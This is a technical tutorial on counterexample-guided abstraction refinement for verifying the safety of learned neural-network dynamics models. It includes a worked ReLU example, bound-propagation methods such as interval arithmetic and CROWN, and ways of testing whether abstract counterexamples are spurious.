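# Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement for learned dynamics models

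## What is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, and what changes when the model is learned?

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, is a method for proving that a system with very many states, or infinitely many, never enters a bad one. A verification tool sorts the states into a manageable number of groups and checks the resulting smaller model. If that model contains a path to a bad state, the tool tests whether the original system can follow the path. Often it cannot, because the grouping has combined states that behave differently in ways that matter. The tool then makes the grouping finer at that place and checks again. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) gave the method its standard form and applied it to hardware designs.

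The same method can be applied to a neural network that predicts how another system behaves. According to *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022), engineers usually train such networks because nobody can write down the system's equations, either because the physics is complicated or because some components are black boxes. Verification then follows what the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls an indirect route: learn a model of the unknown dynamics, build a finite abstraction of the model, and verify the abstraction.

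### Transition systems, safety and model checking

A transition system consists of a set S of states, a subset I of possible initial states, and a relation R that holds between x and x′ when x′ can directly follow x. A run is a sequence of states that begins in I and in which R holds between each state and the next. A safety property specifies a set E of error states and requires that no run reach E. Rümmer (2025) explains in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* that ordinary program correctness can be expressed this way, with the states in which an assertion fails belonging to E. Some requirements are liveness properties instead, such as the requirement that a traffic light will always turn red again, which only an infinite run can violate.

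Model checking settles such questions by exploring every reachable state of a finite model. The model checker either proves that the property holds or returns a path that violates it. Large models are difficult to check because each additional variable multiplies the number of states, an effect known as state explosion. A system whose state is a vector of real numbers has no finite list of states to explore.

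A learned dynamics model is a system of the latter kind. It is a trained neural network f that computes the next state from the current state and an action:

x′ = f(x, u)

The state x might hold a robot's position and heading, and u might be a steering command. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example in which x is a single number between −1 and 1. The next state is x + 0.1·N(x), where N is a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each.

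The learned model f can be treated as a transition system with or without a controller. Without a controller, any permitted action can occur, so R(x, x′) holds whenever some permitted u gives f(x, u) = x′. A safety proof must then cover every possible sequence of actions, which is demanding because most machines can crash if steered badly enough. With a controller π choosing the actions, the system becomes x′ = f(x, π(x)), each state has exactly one successor, and the proof covers only that controller. If π is also a network, it can be combined with f into a single larger network. Some learned models return a probability distribution over next states, so their abstractions also need probabilities on the transitions.

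### Abstraction and why proofs carry over

An abstraction begins with a function h that assigns each state to one of finitely many abstract states, or cells. The simplest choice is a grid. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) considers a vehicle moving in a 50-by-40-unit area and divides each position coordinate and the heading angle into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 cells. Cells can also be defined by predicates, which are true-or-false conditions on states, such as x < 3. Two states share a cell when they agree on every predicate, so k predicates give at most 2ᵏ cells.

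The abstract transitions follow one rule. Cell b can follow cell a if at least one state in a has a successor in b:

R̂(a, b) holds if and only if there are states x and x′ with h(x) = a, h(x′) = b and R(x, x′).

Likewise, a cell is initial if it contains an initial state, and an error cell if it contains an error state. Clarke and colleagues call the result an existential abstraction. Their smallest example is a traffic light that cycles from red to green to yellow and back to red. Merging green and yellow into one cell, "go", gives that cell a transition to itself, because green leads to yellow. The abstract light can therefore stay on "go" forever, which the real light cannot do.

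The abstract model is thus an over-approximation, meaning it contains every behaviour of the original and possibly more. A safety proof for the abstract model therefore carries over to the network. Suppose the network has a run x₀, x₁, …, xₙ that ends in an error state. Then h(x₀) is an initial cell, the rule gives an abstract transition from each h(xᵢ) to h(xᵢ₊₁), and h(xₙ) is an error cell, so the abstract model contains a path to an error cell. If the model checker finds no such path, the network has no such run.

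The argument allows extra transitions in the abstraction but no missing ones. It also requires the abstract states to cover the whole state space, which matters in practice for networks because f can map a state inside the region of interest to a point outside it. Adams and colleagues handle this by adding an abstract state for everything outside the region, with no path back into the region.

A strict proof needs transitions calculated over the whole of each cell, because sampling can miss some. In the sampling approach, one draws random states, applies f, and records which cells follow which. Peper and colleagues draw 10,000 samples for the vehicle above and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the transitions they have not yet observed account for less than 10% of the probability under uniform sampling. They read this as a guarantee that the sampled abstraction contains every transition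 with probability of at least 10%. But their example has 1,000 cells of equal size, so no single transition can have a probability above 0.1%, and the guarantee covers none of them. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take more than 85 million samples, and transitions rarer than that could still be missing.

### The loop of 2000

A proof that the abstraction is safe also holds for the system, but a violation found in the abstraction may not occur in the system. The loop exists to deal with this asymmetry. The steps below follow the formulation of Clarke and colleagues, with their second step divided in two.

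1. Build. Choose an initial abstraction function h and compute the abstract model.
2. Check. Run a model checker on the abstract model. If no path leads from an initial cell to an error cell, stop: the system is safe.
3. Replay. Otherwise the checker returns an abstract counterexample, a path through cells that violates the property. Determine whether the system has a run that passes through these cells in this order. If so, stop and report a real violation.
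4. Split. If the system has no such run, the counterexample is spurious. Divide a cell so that the path disappears, and return to step 2 with the new abstraction.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the last two steps on a system with twelve states, numbered 1 to 12, in four cells of three consecutive states. The checker returns a path through all four cells. Replay starts from the states {1, 2, 3} of the first cell, computes their successors and keeps those in the second cell, {4, 5, 6}. Repeating this leaves only {9] in the third cell and nothing in the fourth, so the path is spurious. The abstract model has a transition from the third cell to the fourth because state 7 has a successor there, but runs along this path reach only state 9 in the third cell, which has no successor in the fourth. The repair splits {7, 8, 9} so that 7 and 9 are in different cells. State 8 is not reached along this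 path and has no successor in the fourth cell, so it could go with either; the implementation puts it with 7.

Every split produces smaller cells, and no cell can be smaller than one state. On a finite system, the loop therefore always ends, either by proving the property or by finding a real counterexample. Clarke and colleagues prove this for a class of properties that includes safety. Their proof requires a finite number of states, so it does not extend to a network over real vectors.

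The experiments were on hardware designs. On three of five public benchmarks, the new method took about the same time as an existing model checker with a simpler reduction. On a fourth it took a little under two thirds of the time, and on the largest, a model of a PCI bus, less than a quarter. The stronger evidence comes from a Fujitsu multimedia processor that still had roughly 500 registers after engineers had simplified the design by hand. Two other model checkers failed on it. The new tool abstracted 144 variables, refined three times, and found a previously unknown bug.

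Software verifiers still use this architecture. Bajczi, Mondok and Molnár (2025) describe one, Theta, as an "abstractor" that searches for an error path and a "refiner" that tests whether the path is feasible. If it isn't, the refiner uses the reason to derive new predicates. Each part can be replaced by another that fills the same role, and this modularity allows a neural network to take the place of the program.

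### What changes with a network

The 2000 method takes its initial predicates from the program's source text. One of its examples has two variables x and y, each with the values 0, 1 and 2, and transition rules of the form "if x < y, then increase x by 1". The conditions in these rules and in the property are x < y, x = y and y = 2, which divide the nine possible pairs of values into five cells. These cells are a good starting point because the program's behaviour changes exactly where one of its conditions changes.

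A network has no such rules to read, but it does have switching points. The common ReLU neuron outputs max(0, z), so its behaviour changes where its input z crosses zero, and one could treat each crossing as a predicate. This would work for the tiny network of Li and colleagues. Its single input passes at most 16 switching points in the first layer, and each of the 17 resulting pieces contains at most 16 more from the second, so the model has at most 289 pieces, which is small. With several inputs and hundreds of neurons per layer, there would be too many pieces to handle, and a neuron's switching point has no particular connection with the property under study.

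In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann encountered this problem in a related setting, where the network is the controller and the dynamics are known. One can treat the network's decision as an ordinary but very complex transition condition, with one case distinction per neuron, and give it to a standard verifier. They tried this with nuXmv, a state-of-the-art model checker, and found refinement on such encodings usually infeasible. Their own tool approximates the network's decision boundary with simple bounds on single variables, and was the only one in their comparison that proved any controller safe. This result is encouraging, but their state variables were bounded integers, so the state space was finite.

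The abstract transitions are harder to compute. The existential rule requires the image of a cell, which is the set of all next states f(x) for x in the cell. Tools could compute such sets symbolically for the hardware designs of 2000. For a network, Adams and colleagues call the exact computation intractable, because the image of even a box-shaped cell can be bent and folded. A tool can instead compute an enclosure, a simple shape that is guaranteed to contain the image. It usually does this by bound propagation, which carries guaranteed limits on the values through the network layer by layer. The tool then adds a transition to every cell that the enclosure touches.

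A two-neuron network shows why enclosures are loose. The network f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) computes the absolute value of x, so it maps the cell [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately between 0 and 1, which bounds their sum only between 0 and 2. If another cell covers the values above 1 up to 2, the abstract model gains a transition to it that no state follows. Splitting the original cell at zero makes one of the neurons constantly 0 on each half, so the enclosure becomes exact and the false transition disappears.

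So with enclosures, a counterexample on a network can be spurious because one of its abstract transitions has no witness, meaning no state that makes the step. Under the existential rule, every abstract transition has a witness, and a path fails only because the witnesses do not form a single run, as with states 7 and 9 above. The refinement step of Clarke and colleagues separates the states that runs reach from the states that make the offending transition, so it requires both sets to be nonempty. If no state makes the transition, the remedy is a tighter enclosure.

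An enclosure can sometimes be tightened without adding cells. Peper and colleagues replace boxes with polytopes, which fit a sheared or stretched image more closely but take longer to test for overlap. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, divides the input region when its bounds are inconclusive and processes tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. These pieces are used only to calculate the bounds and are not added to the model that the checker searches. Avoiding extra cells matters because grids grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Ten intervals per variable give 1,000 cells for the three-variable vehicle and 10²⁶ for a system with 26 variables.

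### Abstraction, network and environment

When verifying a program or chip design, the
program or design is itself the object of interest. A learned dynamics model instead approximates an environment, which is the real system or trusted simulator that the network was trained to predict. There are therefore three objects, the abstraction, the network and the environment, and each step from one to the next needs its own justification. The tool builds the abstraction to contain every behaviour of the network, but nothing in the refinement loop ensures that the network contains every behaviour of the environment.

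Ordinary training does not provide this, because it minimises average prediction error. A model that is good on average comes with no bound on how far the real system may deviate from it (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026, *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*). If a network returns a single next state, even the smallest error puts the true next state outside the model. A property verified on the model carries over to the real system only if the model allows for all deviations. Lützow and colleagues allow for them by adding to a given model the smallest uncertainty sets that cover the measured behaviour.

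How much the model must cover depends on the property. For safety, the states reachable in the model at each time step need only include those reachable in the environment. This is called reachset conformance. Properties about the order of events need trace conformance, which means the model can reproduce every complete sequence of outputs. Lützow and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pendulum at rest that is nudged once, left or right, and then stays where the nudge put it. Both positions are reachable at steps one and two, but the sequence "left, then right" never happens. Lützow and colleagues give probabilistic guarantees for behaviour outside the measured data.

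Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, instead build the learning error into the abstraction, so that the finite model contains the behaviour of the original system and not just the learned one. They demonstrate the method on a 26-variable system after compressing its state to fewer dimensions. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how smooth the unknown dynamics are. Without such an assumption or a measured error bound, a completed proof applies only to the learned network.

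With three objects, a counterexample can fail in two places. When the model checker returns an abstract path to an error cell, the tool first replays it on the network. If the network cannot follow the path, the abstraction is too coarse, and the tool should split a cell or tighten an enclosure. Retraining would be a mistake because the network never predicted the violation, so it has no such error to correct.

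Suppose instead that the network does follow the path, from a start state x₀ to an error state. The original loop would report a real violation here, but so far the violation exists only in the network. The next step is to replay the same actions from x₀ in the environment. The two runs won't match exactly, so the test is whether the environment also ends in an error state. If it does, the violation is real and the controller needs changing. If it does not, the network has mispredicted, and the repair is to retrain it or widen its error bound. Splitting cells cannot remove the path in this case, because the network's run x₀, x₁, …, xₙ is a witness for every transition along it, however fine the partition. Retraining changes f, so every abstract transition computed from the old weights has to be justified again.

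Neither replay helps when the network wrongly predicts that a behavior is safe, because there may be no counterexample to replay. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot, trained mostly in the main corridor, that discovers a rarely used shortcut. The network predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it has no data on the forklifts that drive there, so even a faithful abstraction of the network will omit them. Delgrange would have the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has gathered data there. More data would not always supply the missing information, however. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes cooking robots whose learned state, inferred from camera images, can fail to encode temperature.

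## What does a complete run look like on a small network?

A network with a single input is small enough to verify with pencil and paper. The learned dynamics model below has no controller and no actions, so the next state depends only on the current state x, a number that is never negative:

f(x) = 1 + 0.5x − ReLU(x − 1) + 2.5·ReLU(x − 1.5)

It has two hidden neurons and a direct linear connection from the input to the output. One neuron switches on at x = 1 and the other at x = 1.5, so the graph of f consists of three straight pieces:

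- from 0 to 1, f(x) = 1 + 0.5x, which rises from 1 to 1.5;
- from 1 to 1.5, f(x) = 2 − 0.5x, which falls from 1.5 to 1.25;
- above 1.5, f(x) = 2x − 1.75, which rises from 1.25 without limit.

Every run starts in [0, 1), and the unsafe states are those with x ≥ 3. This network is simple enough to see directly that the system is safe. The start states all move into [1, 1.5), and f maps [1, 1.5] into [1.25, 1.5], so every run stays in [1, 1.5] after its first step. For example, the run from 0 goes through 1, 1.5, 1.25, 1.375 and 1.3125 and converges to 4/3.

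Other states can lead to unsafe values. The network maps x = 1.75 to itself, but this fixed point is unstable because f has slope 2 there. A run that begins slightly above 1.75 doubles its distance from it at every step. A run from 1.9 goes through 2.05, 2.35 and 2.95 and reaches the unsafe value 4.15. No run from the start set reaches 1.9. To prove safety, the loop has to find an abstraction that separates the states reachable from the start set from those that lead to unsafe values.

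### Build, check and replay

The initial abstraction has four cells. Because f is linear between its switching points, its values at the ends of the pieces within a cell determine that cell's exact image. The existential rule then gives the transitions.

| Cell | States | Exact image under f | Possible next cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | [0, 1) | [1, 1.5) | B |
| B | [1, 2) | [1.25, 2.25) | B, C |
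| C | [2, 3) | [2.25, 4.25) | C, D |
| D (unsafe) | [3, ∞) | [4.25, ∞) | D |

The model checker finds the path A→B→C→D. To replay it, the tool starts with all of A and computes its image, [1, 1.5), which lies entirely in B. The next image is (1.25, 1.5]. None of it lies in C, so no run of the network follows the path and the counterexample is spurious.

The transition from B to C is still real, because 2x − 1.75 ≥ 2 when x ≥ 1.875, so the states in [1.875, 2) move into C. Clarke and colleagues call these bad states, and they call the states that the replay reaches, here [1, 1.5), dead-end states. They call the states in between, [1.5, 1.875), irrelevant states, because this replay does not reach them and they do not lead to C.

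The cell to split is B. Under the rule as worded in the tutorial by Peper and colleagues, the tool would instead split C, the cell in which the replayed set first becomes empty. On this network, splitting C cannot succeed, however finely the tool divides it, because the run from 1.9 to 4.15 begins in B. As long as B is a single cell that A leads to, the abstract model contains a path that follows this run into D.

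### Three places to cut B

Any cut from 1.5 to 1.875 separates the dead-end states from the bad ones and so removes the path A→B→C→D. But whether the loop finishes depends on where the cut falls among the "irrelevant" states.

A cut midway between the two sets, at the midpoint 1.6875 of 1.5 and 1.875, divides B into [1, 1.6875) and [1.6875, 2). On the lower part, f takes values from 1.25 up to, but not including, 2 × 1.6875 − 1.75 = 1.625, all of which lie in the lower part. The abstract model can therefore go from A to the lower part but can't leave it. The model checker finds no path to D, so this one split proves the system safe.

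A tool that always bisects cells would cut B at 1.5. This also removes the original path, but f(1) = 1.5, and because the cells are half-open, 1.5 belongs to the upper half. So [1, 1.5) has a transition to [1.5, 2), with x = 1 as its only witness. The upper half still contains the states that lead to C, so the checker returns the path A→[1, 1.5)→[1.5, 2)→C→D.

When the tool replays this path, the network's real run 0, 1, 1.5 visits the first three cells in order. Replay then fails because f(1.5) = 1.25, which is not in the fourth cell. The tool makes the second and last split that bisection needs, halving [1.5, 2) at 1.75. The part [1.5, 1.75) maps to [1.25, 1.75), which stays below the new boundary, so the only reachable cells are A, [1, 1.5) and [1.5, 1.75).

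The refinement heuristic of Clarke and colleagues would also make its first split at 1.5, because it groups the irrelevant states with the bad ones. Its second split would separate the state 1.5 from everything above it, leaving 1.5 in a cell of its own. This would also complete the proof.

The third option is to cut at 1.875, so that the upper part contains exactly the states that move into C. The lower part, [1, 1.875), still has an image, [1.25, 2), that overlaps the upper part, so the checker returns A→[1, 1.875)→[1.875, 2)→C→D. Replay gets no further than the second cell, so the same rule is applied to separate the states in [1, 1.875) that lead to [1.875, 2). Solving 2x − 1.75 ≥ 1.875 gives x ≥ 1.8125, so the next cut is at 1.8125.

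| Split | Cut | Lowest part of B | Its image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.875 | [1, 1.875) | [1.25, 2) |
| 2 | 1.8125 | [1, 1.8125) | [1.25, 1.875) |
| 3 | 1.78125 | [1, 1.78125) | [1.25, 1.8125) |
| 4 | 1.765625 | [1, 1.765625) | [1.25, 1.78125) |

In every row, the image extends up to the previous cut and therefore past the current one. Each new cut is at (c + 1.75)/2, halfway between the previous cut c and the unstable fixed point at 1.75. After n splits the cut is at 1.75 + 0.25/2ⁿ, which is always above 1.75. Each split removes the current counterexample but creates another that is one cell longer. After ten splits the cut is within 0.00025 of the fixed point, and the counterexample passes through 14 cells. The loop never ends, although the system is safe and a single cut elsewhere would have proved it.

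Each new cell in this sequence consists of states that reach D. Together, the cells gradually fill in the set of states in B from which the network becomes unsafe, which is everything above 1.75, but no finite number of them covers it. On a computer, the sequence would stop only because of rounding. In double-precision arithmetic, (c + 1.75)/2 rounds to exactly 1.75 at the 51st cut, and a cut at 1.75 proves safety.

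### Why some cuts prove safety

A cut at c finishes the proof in one split if no state below c has a successor at or above c. States in [1, 1.5] have successors as large as 1.5, so c must be greater than 1.5. States from 1.5 up to c have successors below 2c − 1.75, and these all stay below c only if 2c − 1.75 ≤ c, that is, if c ≤ 1.75. Every cut with 1.5 < c ≤ 1.75 therefore works, and this range covers two thirds of the gap between the dead-end and the bad states. The midpoint of the gap falls in this range, but it might not if the slope above 1.5 were steeper, which would also change the bad states.

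Software verification makes the same distinction between intermediate assertions and inductive invariants. Rümmer calls a condition an intermediate assertion if the earlier steps of a path guarantee it and it is enough to make the rest of the path safe. "x < 1.875" is such a condition at B on the path A→B→C→D. An inductive invariant must meet a further requirement: a step from any state that satisfies it, reachable or not, must lead to a state that also satisfies it. "x < 1.6875" meets this requirement, but "x < 1.875" does not, since f(1.85) = 1.95.

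Rümmer's example is a program that computes Fibonacci numbers by repeatedly adding two variables, a and b. The condition a ≥ 0 holds in every run, but it is not an inductive invariant, because from a = 0 and b = −1 the next value of a is −1. The program never reaches that state, just as the network never reaches 1.85 from its start set. Adding the condition b ≥ 0 makes the invariant inductive. Rümmer describes intermediate assertions as candidates for invariants, and the cuts here can be described the same way. Replay shows which cuts refute the current path, but only the next round of model checking shows whether one of them permanently rules out the unsafe states.

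Refinement can also run forever on other systems. *Symbolic Models and Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems* (2012), which studies systems made of straight pieces like f, states that its repeated splitting may miss an exact finite abstraction even when one exists. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* gives an example of refinement that never terminates on a finite-state system, though its refinement method differs from that of Clarke and colleagues.

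### The same run with interval arithmetic

All the images so far were exact. A tool for larger networks would calculate an enclosure instead, and the cheapest way to do so is interval arithmetic. Take the cell that completed the proof, [1, 1.6875), and bound each term of f separately:

- 1 + 0.5x lies between 1.5 and 1.84375;
- ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 0.6875;
- 2.5·ReLU(x − 1.5) lies between 0 and 0.46875.

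The lower bound on f is 1.5 − 0.6875 + 0 = 0.8125, and the upper bound is 1.84375 − 0 + 0.46875 = 2.3125. The true values lie between 1.25 and 1.625. Because the enclosure extends past 2, the abstract model gains a false transition from [1, 1.6875) to C, which restores the path to D.

The upper bound is too high because it uses two values of x at once. The first and third terms reach their maximum at x = 1.6875, while the subtracted term is 0 only at x = 1. The enclosure of the absolute-value network was loose for the same reason. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) call this the dependency problem in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*. Their proof needs a certain quantity never to be positive. Interval arithmetic gives it an upper bound of 1.5 with one formula and 0 with another that is algebraically equal, so only the second proves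 what they need.

One way to remove the false transition is to split the cell again. This time there is no bad state to guide the split, because no state in [1, 1.6875) moves into C. Smaller cells give tighter intervals, but a single cut at 1.5 is not enough. The upper bounds for the two pieces are 1.75 and 1.8125, both above 1.6875, so both intervals still overlap the part of B that leads to C. Plain interval arithmetic requires at least four pieces. Cuts at 1.25, 1.5 and 1.64 are enough, and the highest upper bound is then 1.6725. In total, the proof now takes four splits, compared with one when the images were exact.

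A tighter enclosure avoids the extra splits. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the standard method, CROWN, which bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of two numbers. The lines preserve each neuron's dependence on x, so opposing terms can cancel. The paper's tool first runs interval arithmetic to find which neurons can switch within the cell.

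On [1, 1.6875], the input x − 1 is never negative, so the first neuron cannot switch and ReLU(x − 1) is simply x − 1. Substituting this gives

f(x) = 2 − 0.5x + 2.5·ReLU(x − 1.5).

This step alone reduces the upper bound from 2.3125 to 1.5 + 0.46875 = 1.96875, which removes the direct transition to C. But the enclosure still overlaps [1.6875, 2), and that cell has a real transition to C.

The second neuron can switch, since its input runs from −0.5 to 0.1875. CROWN bounds it from above by the line that joins the neuron's outputs at those two ends. The line has slope 0.1875/0.6875 = 3/11, so ReLU(x − 1.5) ≤ (3/11)(x − 1) everywhere in the cell. Putting this into the formula and collecting terms gives

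f(x) ≤ 29/22 + (2/11)x,

which equals 1.5 at x = 1 and 1.625 at x = 1.6875. For the lower bound, CROWN uses the fact that the neuron's output is at least 0, which gives f(x) ≥ 2 − 0.5x ≥ 1.15625. The enclosure is therefore [1.15625, 1.625]. It fits inside [1, 1.6875), both false transitions out of B's lower part are gone, and the one-split proof holds again with no added cell.

A tighter lower bound is possible, though the proof does not need one. Any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU function, and a variant called α-CROWN searches for the slope that gives the best bound. Here that slope is 0.2, which makes the x terms cancel and gives f(x) ≥ 1.25, the true minimum.

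The gain from tracking dependencies is usually larger in deeper networks. The network here has one hidden layer, so all the over-approximation arises in the final sum. With more layers, loose bounds on one layer become the inputs to the next, and the over-approximation grows through successive layers, according to *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026). A tool can also tighten a neuron's bounds by solving an optimisation problem for its smallest and largest input, which accounts for dependencies but takes more computation.

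B would have needed the original split even with tighter bounds. Interval arithmetic on the whole of B gives [0.5, 3.25], which adds a false transition from B directly to D. CROWN's linear upper bound lowers the top of this range to 2.25, the exact limit, and removes that transition. The transition from B to C remains because states in [1.875, 2) do move to C.

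## How can one tell whether an abstract counterexample is real for the network?

An abstract counterexample with cells c₀, c₁, …, cₙ is real if at least one run of the network visits these cells in this order and ends in an error state. The exact test follows all candidate runs at once. Let R₀ be the set of start states in c₀. For each later cell, compute

Rₖ₊₁ = f(Rₖ) ∩ cₖ₊₁,

where f(Rₖ) is the set of all next states from Rₖ. Each Rₖ contains exactly the states that a run can occupy at step k after following the path up to that point. If one of the sets is empty, the path is spurious, and the first empty set shows how far runs can follow it. If no set is empty, some run follows the whole path, as Clarke and colleagues prove. When the last cell mixes safe and unsafe states, Rₙ must also contain an unsafe one.

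On the path A→B→C→D from the worked example, the first empty set is R₂.

The test assumes that the network predicts a single next state. In a stochastic model, one path is usually too improbable to violate a property on its own, so a counterexample is a set of paths. A path that the network can follow remains a prediction until someone replays it in the environment.

### Why the exact sets are hard to compute

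Wherever no ReLU neuron switches, f is linear and maps a polytope, a region with flat sides, to another polytope. A tool has to cut any set that crosses a switching point, so one polytope can become several at each step. For example, the network 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) has two linear pieces between 0 and 1, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other falling back to 0. Applying it twice gives four pieces, and ten times gives 1,024.

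With one state variable, the images of neighbouring pieces join into a single interval, which kept the worked example simple. With several variables, they form a bent shape that the tool has to store piece by piece. The tool limits the growth in the number of pieces by discarding everything outside the path's cells. If each cell lies within one linear piece of f, every Rₖ is a single polytope and the exact test takes little computation.

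Smooth activation functions such as tanh turn a set's flat sides into curved ones, which a finite list of linear inequalities cannot describe. Tools generally cannot compute the exact sets for such networks, so they use enclosures instead.

### Searching for a run

The test that takes the least computation is to run the network from a start state and check whether the run follows the abstract path. A single run that does so proves that the path is real. A tool should also accept a run that reaches an error state through other cells, because that run also violates the property.

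A run of a learned dynamics model is a sequence of evaluations of f, whereas simulating a differential equation adds integration error. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe two tools for systems of differential equations, CORA and JuliaReach, that recompute a violating run with guaranteed enclosures before reporting it.

Failing to find a run does not prove that the counterexample is spurious, because the start states that follow a path can be rare. Suppose the start set of the worked example were [1.5, 1.76], and the path visited B five times, C twice and then D. Above 1.75, a state's distance from 1.75 doubles at every step, so a run reaches 3 at the seventh step only if it starts at or above 1.75 + 1.25/128 ≈ 1.75977. Less than 0.1% of the start set qualifies, so a thousand runs from random start states have a 41% chance of including none that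 follow the path.

A gradient search adjusts the start state to raise the final state. If it begins above 1.75, it climbs to 1.76 and finds the run 1.76, 1.77, 1.79, 1.83, 1.91, 2.07, 2.39, 3.03. If it begins at 1.72, the run drops below 1.5 after four steps. The final state then has a slope of −2 with respect to the start state, so the search moves away from the violation. Checking a single candidate run, as Vinzent and colleagues do, can also miss a real counterexample, because the candidate may fail while another run succeeds.

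Gradient search can find many counterexamples but can also miss some, as results from the annual competition for neural-network verifiers show. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal tool that tries a gradient search and then bound propagation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SuperSimple found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN. But it found none in SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems, some with counterexamples designed to elude gradient search. α,β-CROWN found 45 there. Another entrant, SobolBox, reports a property as proved if it finds no violation among its optimised samples. These results are unsound, according to the tool's own description, and it received two penalties for wrong answers on a set of 21 image-generation problems.

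### Bound propagation along the path

To show that a path is spurious, a tool can replace each exact set with an enclosure. It encloses f(R₀), keeps the part inside c₁, encloses the image of that part, and continues along the path. Each part it keeps contains the corresponding exact set, so if any of them is empty, the path is spurious. A non-empty part usually doesn't show that the path is real, because it may consist entirely of states that no run reaches. If the whole enclosure fits inside the next cell at every step, every start state follows the path and the path is real, but running a single start state would have shown that it is real with less computation.

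Enclosures tend to widen along the path because each is computed from the previous one, including its excess width. In the worked example, f(x) = 2 − 0.5x between 1 and 1.5, so each step halves the width of any set in that range. But interval arithmetic bounds 0.5x and ReLU(x − 1) separately and adds their widths, so the enclosure becomes 1.5 times as wide at each step. The table starts from [1.3, 1.4].

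| Step | Exact set | Interval enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1.3, 1.4] | [1.3, 1.4] |
| 1 | [1.3, 1.35] | [1.25, 1.4] |
| 2 | [1.325, 1.35] | [1.225, 1.45] |
| 3 | [1.325, 1.3375] | [1.163, 1.5] |
| 4 | [1.331, 1.338] | [1.081, 1.588] |
| 5 | [1.331, 1.334] | [0.953, 1.931] |
| 6 | [1.333, 1.334] | [0.545, 3.044] |

The enclosure at step 6 extends into the unsafe cell D, although every true state is within about 0.001 of 4/3. Interval replay therefore cannot refute a path that stays in B for five steps and then jumps to D. Cutting the enclosures back to B doesn't help, since it only raises the lower bound at step 5. CROWN's linear bounds do refute the path. On all the exact sets the first neuron is on and the second is off, so CROWN works with 2 − 0.5x itself and its enclosures are exact.

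With several variables, the shape of the enclosure also causes widening. Suppose a model rotates its two state variables by 45 degrees at each step. The state's distance from the origin never changes, but the sides of an upright square enclosure grow by a factor of √2 at each step, because the new square must contain the rotated old one. After ten steps, the enclosure is 32 times as wide as it was at the start. Sasaki and colleagues report a similar effect in a spacecraft-docking problem, where CORA's enclosures grew explosively over 40 seconds although the simulated runs looked stable.

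### One query for the whole path

For ReLU networks, a solver can settle both verdicts with a single query. The query contains variables for the states x₀, …, xₙ, requires each to lie in its cell, and includes one copy of the network for each step. A mixed-integer solver needs a linear description of every neuron y = max(0, z). If earlier bounds show that z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, a switch a that is either 0 or 1 gives

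y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

With a = 1 these constraints force y = z, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. An SMT solver can work directly with the two cases. If the solver finds a solution, the run from its x₀ follows the path. If it proves that none exists, the path is spurious.

The cells often fix many of the switches. The path A→B→C→D has three steps and therefore six neuron copies. Both neurons are off throughout A, both are on throughout C, and the first is on throughout B, so only the second neuron's switch at B is undetermined. If that neuron is off, the next state is at most 1.5 and cannot be in C. If it is on, x₁ must be at least 1.5, but no state in A leads there. Neither case is possible, so the path is spurious.

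In general, m hidden neurons and n steps give up to mn switches and 2ᵐⁿ combinations. The problem is NP-complete, and the known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Practical queries can be much easier than the worst case. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of 100 competition problems that encode random logical formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks. Four tools solved all 100.

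Linear constraints can't describe a smooth activation function exactly, but the solver can use linear constraints that enclose it. If these constraints have no solution, the abstract path is still ruled out. If they do have a solution, it may exist only because the constraints are loose, so the tool has to check it by running the network from the solution's initial state x₀.

The standard file format for verification problems could not express several applications of the same network until VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026. With the older format, the tool must join the copies into one deep network that outputs every intermediate state.

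### When the answer is undecided

The path remains undecided if the search finds no run, no enclosure is empty, and the solver reaches its time limit. The tool can then split the start set, tighten the bounds, or refine the abstraction anyway.

Splitting the start set into pieces makes the enclosures narrower. The path is spurious if replay rules it out for every piece, and real if replay finds a run that follows it from any piece. Sasaki and colleagues report how many pieces two tools needed to verify network controllers for systems described by equations.

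| Problem | Tool | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | CROWN-Reach | 225 | 67 s |
| Double pendulum | JuliaReach | 72 | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | CROWN-Reach | 640 | 135 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | CROWN-Reach | 25 | 22 s |
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 1,024 | 3,466 s |

The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables the tool splits. Tighter enclosures can avoid much of this splitting. CORA represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, which can follow curved boundaries. It proved the quadrotor property in 33 seconds but left the double pendulum undecided.

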